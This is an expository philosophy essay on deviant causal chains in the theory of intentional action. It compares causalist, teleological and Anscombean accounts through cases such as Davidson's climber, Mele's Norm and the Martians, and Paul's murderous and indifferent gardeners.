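This helps with Davidson's original climber. He had been holding the rope firmly and is horrified to see it slip through his hands, which would be strange if he were letting go on purpose. It helps much less with Keil's climber, who has formed the intention to let go now. He has the goal, the movement serves it, and he may not be surprised. To exclude this case, a teleologist has to ask what the climber would have done in other circumstances. If he could have dropped his partner only by unclipping a latch, his hands would still have opened on the rope, and he would not have unclipped the latch. He was therefore not doing whatever would achieve his goal, even though his movement did achieve it.

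### A recipe for counterexamples

Sehon's main argument that no causal definition will work, which he gave in a 1997 paper and again in the 2005 book, comes from deviant chains. Löhrer describes the pattern that such cases follow, and we can write it as a recipe that works on one definition after another:

1. Take the mental state that the definition requires as the cause of the movement.
2. Suppose that this state makes the agent so nervous that she loses control of her body.
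3. Suppose that, by chance, the loss of control produces exactly the movement that the definition requires.

If the definition requires a desire and a belief, the recipe produces Davidson's climber. If it also requires an intention to act now, the recipe produces Keil's. If the intention must last until the movement is over, we need only suppose that it keeps frightening him until then. Sehon concludes that causalists have failed "in their aim of reducing teleological explanation to causal explanation". Wilson speaks of "a global breakdown in the whole project of reduction".

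But the recipe works better against some definitions than others. A climber who lets go out of ordinary panic is not a counterexample to a definition that requires sensitivity. Only the climber with finely tuned nerves could be one, but a counterexample has to be clear, and it is not obvious that he lets go unintentionally.

Mele answers the recipe with a kind of agent whose motor system shuts down when nervousness interferes. Löhrer calls this a myth about Promethean agents, for whom step 3 of the recipe is impossible, and objects that it makes the concept of action too narrow. Nervousness often accompanies intentional action, and some people do their best in an examination or a race only because the thought of doing their best excites them.

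This objection would be good if Mele were proposing that people act intentionally only when they are built like Promethean agents. It is less damaging if he only wants to show that the recipe fails for some possible agents. For those agents, a causal condition would be sufficient for acting in order to achieve a goal, though we may need a different condition for humans.

Even if the recipe defeated every definition anyone could write, that would not by itself refute causalism. Barry distinguishes causalism from the thesis that we can define goals and purposes in terms that do not mention them. Davidson accepted causalism but not this second thesis. He believed that each mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental kinds of event with physical kinds, so he did not expect a reduction.

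The failure of causal definitions of "in order to" is compatible with the view that nobody acts in order to achieve something unless her wanting it is among the causes of what she does. Sunburn is a parallel case. The sun usually burns people's skin by shining on it, but it could also shine through a bottle and start a grass fire that burned someone standing nearby. Her burn would be caused by the sun, but it would not be sunburn. Even if nobody could state a rule that excluded every case like this without using the word "sunburn", we would not conclude that sunburn has nothing to do with being caused by the sun.

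Barry also argues that non-causalists face the same problem. The climber's goal explains why his hands opened, since he would not have panicked without it, but not in the way required for action. Every causally deviant case is therefore *teleologically* deviant too. Sehon can reply that this misuses the word "teleological". The climber's hands did not open *in order to* rid him of his partner, so no teleological explanation of their opening is true. This reply protects the theory, but it assumes we can already tell when "in order to" applies, and a causalist who was allowed to treat "in the right way" as a basic notion would have no trouble with the climber either.

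### The answer to Davidson's challenge

Non-causalists still have to meet Davidson's challenge. As Fritts puts it in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, they must connect an agent's reasons to what she actually does, not only to what she ought to do.

Sehon and Löhrer answer with counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. In Löhrer's example, I could both meet my friends and get a coffee at a café, but I go there only to meet my friends. If they had been at the cinema, I would have gone to the cinema. If I had not had the goal of meeting them, I would have stayed at home, even if I could have got a coffee at the café. Someone who went only for the coffee would have done neither. The two explanations therefore support different predictions about other situations, and we can use these predictions to find out which explanation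 is true.

In their 2016 paper *The Davidsonian Challenge to the Non-Causalist*, Löhrer and Sehon add that the causalist is no better placed to identify the reason someone acted on. He says it is the reason that caused the act, but he can't observe the chain of events from a desire for company through the brain to the legs. To find out which reason was the cause, he has to ask the same questions about cinemas and coffee.

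This is a fair point about evidence, but Davidson was asking what makes it true that someone acted on one motive and not another. Löhrer and Sehon reply that a teleological fact makes it true, namely that the agent directed her behaviour at this goal, while the causalist thinks a causal fact does. They argue that neither side can establish its answer without assuming what it needs to prove.

Walden is reluctant to call this a draw. Perhaps nobody can define causation either, but we have to accept that because we can't understand the world without it. We need a reason to accept a new basic notion, and it is not obvious that we have one for goal-direction. This objection has some force, but the causalist's answer isn't wholly in familiar terms either. It requires causation *in the right way*, and so far we understand "causation" from other contexts but not "in the right way".

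### What makes the counterfactuals true

Sehon agrees that a statement about what would have happened needs something to make it true. In his 2016 book he says that "the relevant counterfactuals are grounded in the teleological facts". For example, my goal of meeting my friends makes it true that I would have followed them to the cinema. This isn't circular, because we use the counterfactuals to find out the goal, and the goal makes them true. But it means that the answer to Davidson's challenge is the teleological fact rather than the counterfactuals, and Sehon tells us only that we can't analyse this fact further.

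The counterfactuals are not entirely reliable evidence either. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Suppose he would still have turned it up if his wife had been out. This suggests that he wanted to scare the cat. But he may have done it to annoy her, and would have done it to scare the cat only if she had been out.

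Fritts has a similar case, which Capraru quotes. A woman buys eggs because she is attracted to the stallholder, and she also plans to make omelettes. If the stallholder had been away, it seems she would have bought the eggs anyway, for the omelettes. Fritts replies that the omelettes did not actually motivate her and that the stallholder's absence alone would not have changed this, so she would have stayed at home.

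Capraru constructs a case where this reply fails. He goes to the supermarket because avocados are thirty per cent cheaper on Thursdays. He is also running out of yogurt, but he never thinks of it because he has already decided to go for the avocados. If he had heard that there was no discount, he would have gone through his usual checklist, noticed that he needed yogurt, and gone to the same shop. Nothing else has to change, because he always uses the checklist when in doubt. He went for the avocados, even though he would have gone without the discount.

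Capraru directs this objection at Fritts, who holds that an action depends on its reason in just this way. Sehon can reply that it counts against only one test, and that others still identify the avocados as the reason, since Capraru would have gone across the road if they had been on sale there. He can also say that such tests hold only "other things being equal". But someone must decide which other things to hold equal. A causalist can leave the checklist out because it played no part in producing the trip. If Sehon says the same, he is relying on facts about what produced the action to decide which counterfactuals matter.

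Some causalists have the same difficulty, since backup causes are a well-known problem for anyone who defines causation by what would have happened without the cause. A causalist who thinks that a cause actually produces its effect can say more simply that the yogurt produced nothing that day. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, described the debate as a stalemate in which causalists have no causal notion of deviance and teleologists have trouble with counterfactual situations.

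### Whatever it took

Sehon also uses counterfactuals to show that teleological explanations aren't causal ones in disguise. According to Walden, he thinks that the explanation of Telemachus's journey implies two of them:

- If Telemachus had not had the goal of finding his father, he would not have gone to Sparta.
- If finding his father had required going to Troy instead, he would have gone to Troy.

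Sehon says a causal explanation implies only something like the first statement, that Telemachus would not have gone if he had not *wanted* to find his father. The statement about Troy makes the explanation teleological. It means, roughly, that he would have done whatever it took to find him.

Walden doubts that we mean this. When we ask why Telemachus went to Sparta, he argues, it doesn't help to hear that he would have gone anywhere. Walden seems to take "whatever it took" too literally. Larry would have crossed the road for his haircut if Gus had moved, but he would not have flown to Paris. Once we know that his goal was a haircut, we know roughly where he would and would not have gone. Sehon's condition does need to refer to the agent's beliefs, because Telemachus would still have gone to Sparta if his father had been in Troy but everyone had told him to ask in Sparta.

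With that addition, the condition is very close to the sensitivity that some causalists already require. In the case of the pianist who wants to seem nervous, Smith, like Sehon, keeps the goal fixed and asks whether the behaviour would have changed if the means had. But Smith and Peacocke offer sensitivity as a condition on how a mental state causes a movement. Sehon's statement about Troy therefore distinguishes his view from the simple causal theory, but not from causalism in general.

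Sehon's condition also inherits the problems of sensitivity. The calm climber lets go on purpose while a hidden device stands ready to force his hands open. If dropping his partner had required him to unclip a latch, the device would have opened his hands on the rope before he reached the latch. Sehon's test therefore implies, falsely, that he was not aiming to drop his partner. Peacocke can set the device aside because it was not part of the process that moved the climber's hands. But that process should not matter to Sehon, who holds that whether behaviour is an action is a separate question from what caused it.

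### Norm and the Martians

Mele has tried to show that this independence is the weak point of the approach. In his story, Norm intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read this intention in his mind, paralyse his body, and then move it with electrical jolts so that his muscles and joints do just what climbing the ladder requires. If they detect any sign that he is about to change his mind, they immediately return control of his body to him.

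The Martians move Norm's body up the ladder as he planned, and the movement serves a goal he values. If the hat had been in the garage, they would have taken him there. A teleological account therefore seems to imply that he climbs the ladder in order to get his hat. Mele says that Norm isn't acting at all, because the Martians are moving him.

Sehon replies that Norm does act. If Norm had intended to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his finger on the trigger, Sehon says, we would hold him fully responsible, which is evidence that he did it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that anyone who doubts that squeezing the trigger was Norm's action will also doubt that he is responsible for it. That seems right. We would certainly blame Norm for what he intended, but we can blame people for intentions they never carry out.

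Sehon's better argument is a comparison with Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. A tiny device that doctors put in the finger can move it in all the ways Jane once could. Another device in her brain detects when she is about to move the finger, and a computer then makes it move as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat what she does with that finger like anything else she does.

The reviewer objects to this with the case of Jaya, whose nerves can't carry out any of her intentions. A computer moves her whole body in the same way. The reviewer says that the computer, not Jaya, raises her hand, so her hand's rising isn't an action, and neither is the movement of Jane's finger. But Sehon seems to be right about Jane. The climber with the artificial hand lets go on purpose, and it is hard to see why replacing nerves with a machine should matter more than replacing fingers with one.

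Sehon may still be wrong about Norm. Jane's device has no purposes of its own, whereas the Martians decide to carry out Norm's intention and could have decided otherwise. If they are so devoted to Norm that they would never refuse, they are much like Jane's device, and Sehon's view that Norm acts becomes more attractive. That view becomes less attractive if they would have left him on the ground had the hat been ugly.

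The reviewer earlier suggested a variation in which the Martians take over before Norm has any desire or intention to climb. Sehon agrees that Norm isn't acting in this case. He points out that Norm would be amazed to find his body walking to the ladder, and that this amazement would make no sense if he were climbing it for a purpose. The reviewer replies that people do surprise themselves. In his example, he is deep in thought about Sehon's book when he finds himself by the kitchen stove, and only someone who knows him well can see that he came for the freshly baked cookies.

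In another variation, Norm wants to climb the ladder and also wants to clean the garage, but hasn't yet formed an intention to do either. The Martians foresee that he would soon decide to climb, and they move him up the ladder before he does. The reviewer thinks Sehon must now say that Norm acts, and asks how the mere presence of a desire could make such a difference. Sehon could instead treat this like the previous case, since a man who merely wants to climb a ladder would still be amazed when his legs started towards it. But amazement is at most a sign that someone isn't acting. If Norm were daydreaming and noticed nothing until he had the hat in his hand, his climb would be no more an action than if he had been amazed all the way up.

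Mele maintains that his original example succeeds despite Sehon's arguments. He takes such cases to suggest that teleologists need causalism, because explaining why Norm doesn't climb the ladder himself requires mentioning how his movements came about. Barry agrees, and says that Norm's goals are not causally related to his behaviour because the Martians' wish to help is what moves him. But this can't be quite right about Mele's story. The Martians act on what they read in Norm's mind, so his intention is among the causes of his climbing. This is a heteromesial chain, and the simple causal theory counts Norm as acting, just as Sehon does. A causalist who disagrees has to say that the intention did not cause the climbing in the right way. His only advantage over the teleologist is that he can look for the difference between this case and ordinary action in the causal history, where it seems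 to be.

Barry's own case against Wilson is weaker. Evan, a powerful hypnotist, makes Marti want to impress him and believe that buying hockey tickets would do it. She buys the tickets, but Barry says she does not do so intentionally. It seems more natural to say she bought them on purpose and Evan is to blame for her purpose. The case raises the question of whether she acted freely, which a theory of acting for a reason need not settle.

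### Causal in another sense

Stoutland shares many of Sehon's views, including that physics will never explain why people do things for reasons and that an explanation by reasons presents an act as the agent saw it. But he thinks such explanations are usually causal.

Sehon assumes that a causal explanation has to rest on general laws. He argues that beliefs could causally explain behaviour only if they were brain states, and that since they are not, they must explain it in some other way. Stoutland rejects the assumption about laws. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, he says that an effect is something that *derives from* its cause. On his view, a causal explanation makes it intelligible why something happened that would otherwise not have happened, and this needs no law.

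In his example, Klaus gives money to a beggar because, as he sees it, she is poor. He would not have given her anything on this occasion without that reason. This does not mean that he always gives money to people he thinks are poor, or even that he would do so again in exactly the same circumstances. Her need was enough to bring about the gift without making it inevitable.

By this standard, Sehon's own explanations are causal. He says that Telemachus would not have gone to Sparta without the goal of finding his father, and Stoutland replies that this is a claim about what produced the journey. Sehon argues that teleological and causal explanations support different counterfactuals, because teleological explanations refer to goals and causal ones to desires. Stoutland answers that this shows only that having a goal differs from having a desire.

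He also thinks that Sehon conflates describing an action by its goal with explaining it. When I raise my arm to a friend across the street, we need to know what I mean by the movement before we can describe it as waving. But that description doesn't explain why I am waving. I am waving because she waved at me, and her wave is not a goal of mine. Stoutland adds that someone may comfort a crying child, or swim every morning for the pleasure of it, without treating this as a means to anything. Sehon could correctly say that the goal in such cases is just to comfort the child or to swim, but this would not explain why the person is doing it.

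Stoutland's objection is persuasive against the claim that explanations by goals have nothing to do with causes, but it doesn't help with the climber. His hands would not have opened if he had not wanted to be rid of his partner, and we can understand why they did once we hear how much his own wish frightened him. So the opening of his hands derives from his reason in Stoutland's general sense, and we still need to distinguish this from the way Klaus's gift derives from his own reason.

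Capraru thinks that Wilson, Sehon and others have met Davidson's original challenge but face another. People very often do what they have reason to do, which looks like an enormous coincidence if their reasons and purposes have no causal influence on what they do. Wilson calls it "a fundamental fact about genuine agency" that people don't try to do things unless they have some objective in view. Sehon would like a deeper explanation but does not expect one. He says that each purposeful act has its own causal history, but "these instances will not have a common causal story", at least in the terms of physical science.

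Human rationality comes and goes for ordinary reasons, so it is odd to call it a fundamental fact. Capraru ate the pie because he was short of sleep, and he ate sensibly the next day because he had slept. Physicists may well have nothing general to say about this, but psychologists might. Capraru compares rationality to biological adaptation. Physicists will probably never give a general description of natural selection, since the traits it selects for vary so much between organisms. But biologists don't infer from this that the purposes of claws and wings have nothing to do with how they came about.

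## Doubts that the right kind of causation can be analysed

Davidson thought that reasons explain an action by causing it in the right way, and that nobody would ever be able to say what the right way is. Most later causalists accepted the first claim and tried to disprove the second. Some philosophers think these attempts were bound to fail. Those on Davidson's side keep the phrase "in the right way" and leave it unexplained. Followers of the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe think the search was a mistake, because an intention and an action are not two events that need a link between them.

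### Why Davidson gave up

In "Freedom to Act", Davidson considers what we would have if someone succeeded in analysing the right kind of causation. The analysis would list conditions under which an intentional action of a certain type always occurs. That list would be a law, and like the formula for the speed of a falling stone, it would not need to mention causes. Davidson thinks we have to talk of causes only where we lack detailed laws. In a passage that Keil quotes, Davidson calls unavoidable mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance". He thinks this ignorance is permanent for actions, because the law would have to connect beliefs and desires with movements of the body.

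Davidson rules out strict laws of this kind because we credit people with desires in light of everything else they seem to want and believe, trying to make them reasonable overall. If a climber wants to be safe but doesn't let go, we suppose that he also loves his partner, or fears prison, or thinks the rope will hold them both, rather than conclude that a law of nature has failed. Such qualifications are endless, so "anyone who wants this and believes that will let go" never becomes exceptionless. Davidson thought that if we did find an exceptionless law, it would no longer be about beliefs and desires.

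Keil adds that Davidson can't use one popular repair, the sensitivity condition. For Davidson, causation holds between two events however we describe them, whereas the sensitivity condition also depends on the intention's content. Keil is right about Davidson, but Peacocke and Bishop don't have to share Davidson's view of causation.

Davidson also seems to move too quickly from an analysis to a law. To drown is, roughly, to die because liquid has stopped one's breathing. This definition mentions a cause and distinguishes drowning from other deaths in water. But we can't use it to predict who will drown, and there is no strict law from which we could predict that. Similarly, Peacocke's condition applies to a movement that an intention has already caused, and we can't use it to predict when intentions will cause movements. So a definition that keeps the word "cause" could be correct even if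 there are no strict laws about the mind.

Davidson could reply that the definition of drowning is only rough. Floodwater that brings down a wall on a man's chest also stops his breathing, but he hasn't drowned. We can exclude this case by adding that the liquid must fill the airways, and we can add further conditions if other counterexamples turn up. Davidson would expect a definition of action to need such additions forever. That may be true, but it is a reason to expect an imprecise definition rather than none.

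### Leaving it to the physiologists

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 1970 that philosophers need not specify the right kind of causation. He thought that wants and beliefs cause intentional actions by a characteristic route, but that it is unfair to expect a philosophical analysis to describe this route, since doing so would take a great deal of neurophysiology. Keil discusses this strategy under the name "Gricean deference", because Paul Grice had made a similar proposal about perception.

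Keil objects that physiologists could look for a feature common to the deviant cases only after someone had decided which movements were unintentional. He compares deviance with the side effects of a medicine. A side effect is an effect that nobody wanted, and side effects share no physical property that distinguishes them from the drug's main effect. Similarly, nothing in the laws of nature marks a causal chain as deviant. Even after the cases are sorted, physiologists may find only a long list of different malfunctions.

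But doctors often pick out a disease by its symptoms and later discover a single cause. Keil concedes that cases like the climber's may, as Mele says, have something physiological in common. His stronger point is that in the case of the gunman and the pigs, the gunman's brain, nerves and finger all worked perfectly, so a physiologist would find nothing wrong. Keil therefore thinks, unlike most writers on the subject, that consequential deviance is harder to deal with than basic deviance.

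### What deviant chains deviate from

Keil also asks what deviant chains deviate from. They don't deviate from the laws of nature, and he denies that, strictly speaking, they deviate from the agent's plan either. The gunman never thought about pigs, so his plan didn't exclude them.

Keil compares plans with novels. Flaubert never says in *Madame Bovary* whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it, whereas a real person either has one there or doesn't. A plan to kill someone also leaves most details open, and what actually happens settles them all. Some ways of settling them make the causal chain deviant and others don't, but none contradicts the plan.

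Keil answers that we can identify the deviation only afterwards. Before the gunman fires, he can rely only on a vague assumption that things will go normally. Once he learns about the pigs, he can say, "I didn't mean to do it like that." Keil regards this as a more specific statement of the intention the gunman already had, not a change of mind. A deviant chain departs from the course of events that would have matched this later statement.

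Keil thinks this is a problem for causalists, because they can appeal only to attitudes that existed before the movement and helped to cause it, but the attitude that shows the chain to be deviant comes later.

One might object that the gunman could say anything he liked afterwards. Keil replies that the gunman's state of mind while he was deciding what to do already fixed what he would have said if someone who knew the future had told him about the pigs. Keil needs a fact like this anyway, because he accepts that a chain can be deviant even if nobody ever finds out, as when a bullet that seemed to fly straight really bounced off a rock. But Keil's reply removes most of the problem for causalists. If the gunman was already disposed to reject the route through the pigs before he fired, a causalist can appeal to that disposition to say which results are intentional, even if it caused nothing.

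Keil also treats agents' later statements unevenly. He imagines a woman who is determined to die and prepares four methods at once. They interfere with one another, she survives, and three days later she dies of pneumonia. She might say "So be it", but Keil answers that this only covers up her not having intended what happened. If the gunman's "not like that" reveals what he intended all along, it is not obvious why her acceptance doesn't do the same. Keil's reason is that nobody can intend what they could not foresee. This is plausible, but it makes her case depend on what she could foresee rather than on her later judgement.

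His answer helps least with the climber, who didn't have even a vague plan for how his intention would get his hands to open. If he says "I didn't mean to do it like that", he is telling us that he lost control of his hands, which we already knew, but he isn't explaining what losing control consists in.

### A separate standard for each kind of act

Torbjörn Tännsjö is less troubled by the failure to find a general rule. In *On deviant causal chains* (2009), he argues that we don't need one. In a passage that Schlosser quotes, he says that every type of action "carries its own criteria of rightness with respect to causal chains". To loosen his grip intentionally, the climber must have control of his hands, and in this case Tännsjö accepts Schlosser's requirement about content. Kicking a ball requires less, since the desire need only cause the leg movements, and bending the ball like Beckham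 requires something else. Tännsjö thinks we have a clear enough sense of these differences without a theory.

This doubt has some merit. An actor who has to weep on stage may think about a dead pet until grief brings on the tears. Grief comes between his intention and his tears, just as fear comes between the climber's intention and the opening of his hands, and he has no more direct control over his tear glands than the climber has over his fingers. Yet he weeps on purpose, so the kind of cause that keeps the climber's act from being intentional is also the normal means of weeping intentionally.

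Schlosser objects that Tännsjö never specifies any of these separate standards. He also argues that his own account covers all the examples. On this account, only the basic action, such as the kicking movement, has to respond to the content of the intention, while a further result, such as the curve of the ball, only has to match what the agent intended. One could treat the actor the same way, since he thinks about the pet intentionally and the tears follow as he planned.

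However, Freud's servant also planned his emotion, since he counted on his nerves to make him drop the vase. If the actor's weeping is intentional because things went as he planned, it is hard to see why the servant's letting go isn't. Tännsjö can say that weeping and letting go have different standards for being intentional.

Unfamiliar acts are a bigger problem for Tännsjö's view. Someone who hears for the first time of a cursor that moves in response to brain signals can often tell whether the user moved it on purpose. She has no standard for this type of act yet, so she must be relying on something more general. She may be comparing the case with familiar ones, such as moving a hand. But then Tännsjö needs to say which similarities matter, and his answer would be at least the beginning of a general account.

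### What causalism explains without an analysis

Suppose that "in the right way" cannot be analysed. Causalists can still distinguish Larry's wish for a haircut from his wish for a cream soda, because a wish that doesn't cause the trip at all doesn't cause it in the right way. Philosophers are used to theories that state a requirement without giving a full analysis. For example, it is informative that nobody can know something false, even though philosophers have never agreed on what turns a true belief into knowledge. Some, including Timothy Williamson, think that no analysis of knowledge is possible.

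But the missing analysis affects more than a few strange accidents. Davidson's poisoner wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way. Suppose the second wish shames him into sitting with Charles, where he sees how badly Charles is suffering and poisons him purely out of mercy. Both wishes helped cause the poisoning, and each gave him some reason for it, but only one was the reason for which he did it. To answer Davidson's own challenge and say which, a causalist has to rely on the unexplained phrase and say that mercy caused the act "in the right way" and the other wish did not.

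Keil makes a related complaint that Davidson gives no independent description of the effective reason. Davidson picks the reason that best explains the act and calls it the cause, which does not tell us much. So while the phrase remains unexplained, causalists can rule out some reasons as the agent's reason for acting, but when several reasons contributed, they can't always tell which one it was.

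### Knowledge that is the cause of what it understands

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes a deep opposition between theories that explain intentional action in terms of a mental state of intention and theories that do not. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) inspired many theories of the second kind.

Many people take Wittgenstein's question about raising an arm to ask what we must add to the arm's going up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, critics call this an "additive" or "decompositional" picture, because it builds action out of simpler parts. These critics think there are no such parts. Steps make up a waltz because of how they fit together, not because a further event causes them. Aristotle distinguished a thing's *formal* cause, which makes it the kind of thing it is, from its *efficient* cause, which brings it about.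 On one common reading of Anscombe, thought is the formal cause of action.

Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down. If we ask him why, he says that he is working a pump. If we keep asking, he says that he is filling the house's water supply, that he is poisoning the people who live there, and that he wants to be rid of them for political reasons. His answers describe what he is doing in several ways, ordered from means to end. He acts intentionally only under descriptions that he would recognise. If he said, "I wasn't aware I was pumping," he was not pumping intentionally. He also doesn't have to watch himself to find out what he is doing, whereas we have to watch him.

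Anscombe calls an agent's knowledge of what she is doing *practical knowledge*. She takes from Thomas Aquinas the idea that such knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge comes from the thing known. Her example is a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match it, the man has made a mistake in what he did. The list sets the standard for his shopping, and an agent's thought about what she is doing similarly sets the standard for what she does.

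This account works well for actions that take a long time. A woman writing a letter may stop to cook a snack. She is still writing the letter while she is at the stove, though nothing about her movements there makes this true. The encyclopedia reports an argument that her representation of herself as writing the letter makes it true, because it guides what she does and holds the stages of the action together. Such a thought is more than an event that came before the writing and started it.

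Davidson's climber learns that the rope is slipping by feeling it slip. If we asked him why he was letting go, he would say that he wasn't. On this view, his desire, his fright and the opening of his hands follow one another but do not form an action, so there is no need to look for a fault in the link between them.

Davidson gave a well-known counterexample to the requirement that agents know what they are doing. A man presses hard on a stack of paper to make ten carbon copies. He doubts that the tenth is coming out, so he doesn't know that he is making ten, but if he is, he is doing it intentionally. In reply to such examples, some of Anscombe's followers require only belief, or only knowledge of the action under a simpler description, such as pressing on the paper. Hunter argues in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that Davidson and Anscombe nonetheless held very similar views about what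 practical knowledge is and why action needs it.

### Horst's argument from accident

David Horst's "Actions and Accidents" (2015) argues that the trouble with causalism is systematic. When someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that she is doing what she intends. Horst thinks causalism is poorly suited to explaining this.

According to *Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul 2011), causalism is open to this charge because it holds that an intention both represents an action and causes a movement, and could do either without the other. A man can picture himself building a squirrel house without intending to build one, and someone's intention can cause a movement that has nothing to do with what she intends. Causalism requires that the intention cause the movement and that the movement match what the intention represents. If these requirements are separate, a person can meet both by luck,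 as the nervous climber does. We could add a third requirement to exclude the luck, but if it is separate from the other two, a person could meet it by luck too.

Horst proposes instead that an intention is a special kind of cause, because representing its effect is essential to it. Anscombe is less clear on whether intentions are causes. Her readers disagree about whether she thought practical knowledge was an efficient cause as well as a formal one.

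A causalist who requires sensitivity has a good reply to Horst. Her third requirement concerns how the first two are related, so it isn't just an addition to them. When the calm climber's grip loosens by half, it loosens that much *because* he intended that amount. The match between intention and movement therefore has an explanation, so there seems to be a good sense in which it is no accident.

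Horst's defender can point to the man whose nerves were tuned for a single second by a blow to the head, since he has such nerves only by accident. But he may still act during that second, just as a blind man who recovers his sight by chance may see. "No accident" therefore can't mean that luck plays no part anywhere. Once we say which kind of luck matters, it is no longer obvious that a causal theory can't exclude it.

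### Paul's two gardeners

Paul argues that Anscombe's followers face a deviance problem of their own. She develops it from two versions of the man at the pump that Anscombe had discussed. Both men are gardeners who move their arms in exactly the same way, and both know that the water is poisoned and that the people in the house will drink it. The Murderous Gardener wants to kill them, while the Indifferent Gardener doesn't care whether they die and only wants to earn his pay.

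The Murderous Gardener aims to poison the people in the house, while the Indifferent Gardener foresees the poisoning as a side effect. But the Indifferent Gardener knows without watching himself that he is poisoning them, since he knows what is in the water and that he is pumping it. If practical knowledge of this sort determines what someone does intentionally, both men poison the household intentionally. Paul calls the second case *deviant formal causation*. The Indifferent Gardener's act has the form of an intentional poisoning and matches what he knows he is doing, but only because the water at hand happens to contain poison.

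An Anscombean might say that the two men would answer the question "Why?" differently. Paul replies that people often disown things they fully intended, so something must make their answers true. The Indifferent Gardener could also truthfully say that he is poisoning the household in order to earn his pay, because he has to fill the tank and there is no other water.

A better suggestion is that the men reasoned differently. The Murderous Gardener reasoned from killing to poisoning to pumping, while the Indifferent Gardener reasoned from pay to pumping and only afterwards inferred that he would also be poisoning people. Paul doubts that we can separate the Indifferent Gardener's two steps, because the gardener knew about the poison while deciding what to do and decided to go ahead anyway.

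One could also accept the result. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that we intend all the consequences of our actions that we foresee as certain or probable. Paul sees some sense in this, because the gardener did accept the deaths when he took on the job. But she thinks we need the distinction between aims and side effects to judge people's conduct. Anscombe called Sidgwick's view "obviously incorrect".

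We can't draw the distinction by looking at what the men desire, either. Paul takes an example from Jonathan Bennett, in which a bomber kills civilians to terrify the rest of the population. Strictly, the bomber only needs them to *seem* dead until the war is over, but it would be absurd to call their actual deaths a side effect, so desire picks out too little here. Desire can also pick out too much. If the Indifferent Gardener were a reluctant sadist, the deaths would please him, but he might still be resolved to do nothing extra to bring them about.

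Paul argues that an intention is a commitment to doing something, and that this commitment is neither a belief nor a desire. We can find out what the gardener is committed to by asking what he would do if the household switched to bottled water. The Murderous Gardener would look for another way to poison them. The Indifferent Gardener would not, but if the pump broke he would look for another way to fill the tank. Paul holds that a causal theory can explain these differences, because each man's commitment causes his efforts. But she thinks that Setiya and Velleman, causalists who treat intention as a kind of belief, have the same problem as the Anscombeans.

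### Comparing the two problems

Paul concludes that deviance is a problem for everyone, but she denies that this leaves causalists and Anscombeans equally well placed. A causalist can accept much of what Anscombe says, for example that we usually know what we are doing without watching ourselves. An Anscombean has a harder time explaining how a thought gets a body to move. If the Anscombean says that the agent's knowledge is the formal cause of the action and that something else is its efficient cause, the original problem returns, because that other cause could produce the movement in the wrong way.

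Causalism has the worse problem in one respect, because the climber's case raises the question of whether he acts at all. The Indifferent Gardener pumps water intentionally on either theory, and the only question is whether he also poisons people intentionally.

But Anscombe's followers probably haven't solved the climber's case either. In Keil's version, the climber has decided to let go now. Without having looked at his hands, he thinks, "I am letting go, to be rid of him," and at that moment nervousness makes them open. He has an answer to the question "Why?", and his hands seem to do what he thinks he is doing. An Anscombean can say that he doesn't know he is letting go, because he *isn't* letting go and his hands are only coming open. That is correct, but the theory was supposed to explain the difference between the two.

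She might compare this with perception. Someone who hallucinates a scene that happens to be in front of him doesn't see it, but this doesn't show that seeing is hallucinating plus something else. Perhaps seeing is basic, and we understand the hallucination as a failure to see. Letting go could likewise be basic, and the climber's case a failure to do it. This position is consistent, but, as with Sehon's basic notion of a goal, a causalist can equally treat "in the right way" as basic.

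Paul's treatment of the gardeners also depends on the phrase Davidson left unexplained. Suppose the Murderous Gardener hears about the bottled water and is so agitated that he knocks a tin of poison into it. His commitment has caused him to poison the household after all, but he made no effort to do so. Paul's test is about what efforts the gardeners would make, so to apply it we must already be able to tell an effort from a movement caused by agitation.

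A causalist who accepts Paul's view of intention therefore relies on one unexplained notion, which she can apply to both the climber and the gardeners. An Anscombean who treats action as basic still needs something else to distinguish aims from side effects, so the causalist has a modest advantage. She would lose it if Anscombe's followers could show how practical knowledge itself contains the order of means and ends, and Paul doesn't claim to have proved that they can't.

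## Cases on which the accounts disagree, and what people judge about them

The accounts that try to improve on the simple causal theory all aim to show that the nervous climber does not let go on purpose, so his case is little help in choosing between them. They disagree much more about cases in which something outside the agent's nervous system carries out the intention.

### The neurophysiologist

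In Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist can tell from a patient's brain state what the patient intends to do, and on one occasion decides to produce exactly the motor impulses that the intention requires. The patient intends to raise his arm, the neurophysiologist stimulates the nerves, and the arm goes up. If the patient had intended to raise it only halfway, the neurophysiologist would have sent different impulses and the arm would have stopped there.

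The movement therefore varies with the intention, as Peacocke's condition requires. But he doesn't think the patient acts, so he also requires that the chain from intention to movement not run through another person's intentions. According to Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, philosophers widely agree that the patient in cases like this one doesn't act.

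Peacocke's addition gives the verdict he wants, but it doesn't follow from the sensitivity condition, so we still need to know why another person's intention should matter when a nerve impulse doesn't. Bishop, who coined the word "heteromesial" for such chains, answers that how the patient's body moves is entirely up to the neurophysiologist. He thinks this holds even if the neurophysiologist has a general policy of doing what the patient intends, presumably because the neurophysiologist could drop it.

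Bishop's rule, that any feedback must go to the agent's own mind, excludes fewer chains than Peacocke's, because it allows some that pass through a second agent. If the neurophysiologist watches the arm rise and adjusts the current, the feedback goes to him, so by Bishop's rule the patient is not acting.

### A nurse and a damaged nerve

Suppose instead that a nurse presses together the two ends of a patient's severed nerve, which lets signals cross. The patient intends to raise his arm, and it goes up. He surely raises it himself, and neither rule implies otherwise. The nurse intends to keep the nerve connected, but the patient's intention doesn't affect hers, so the causal chain includes her fingers but not her intentions.

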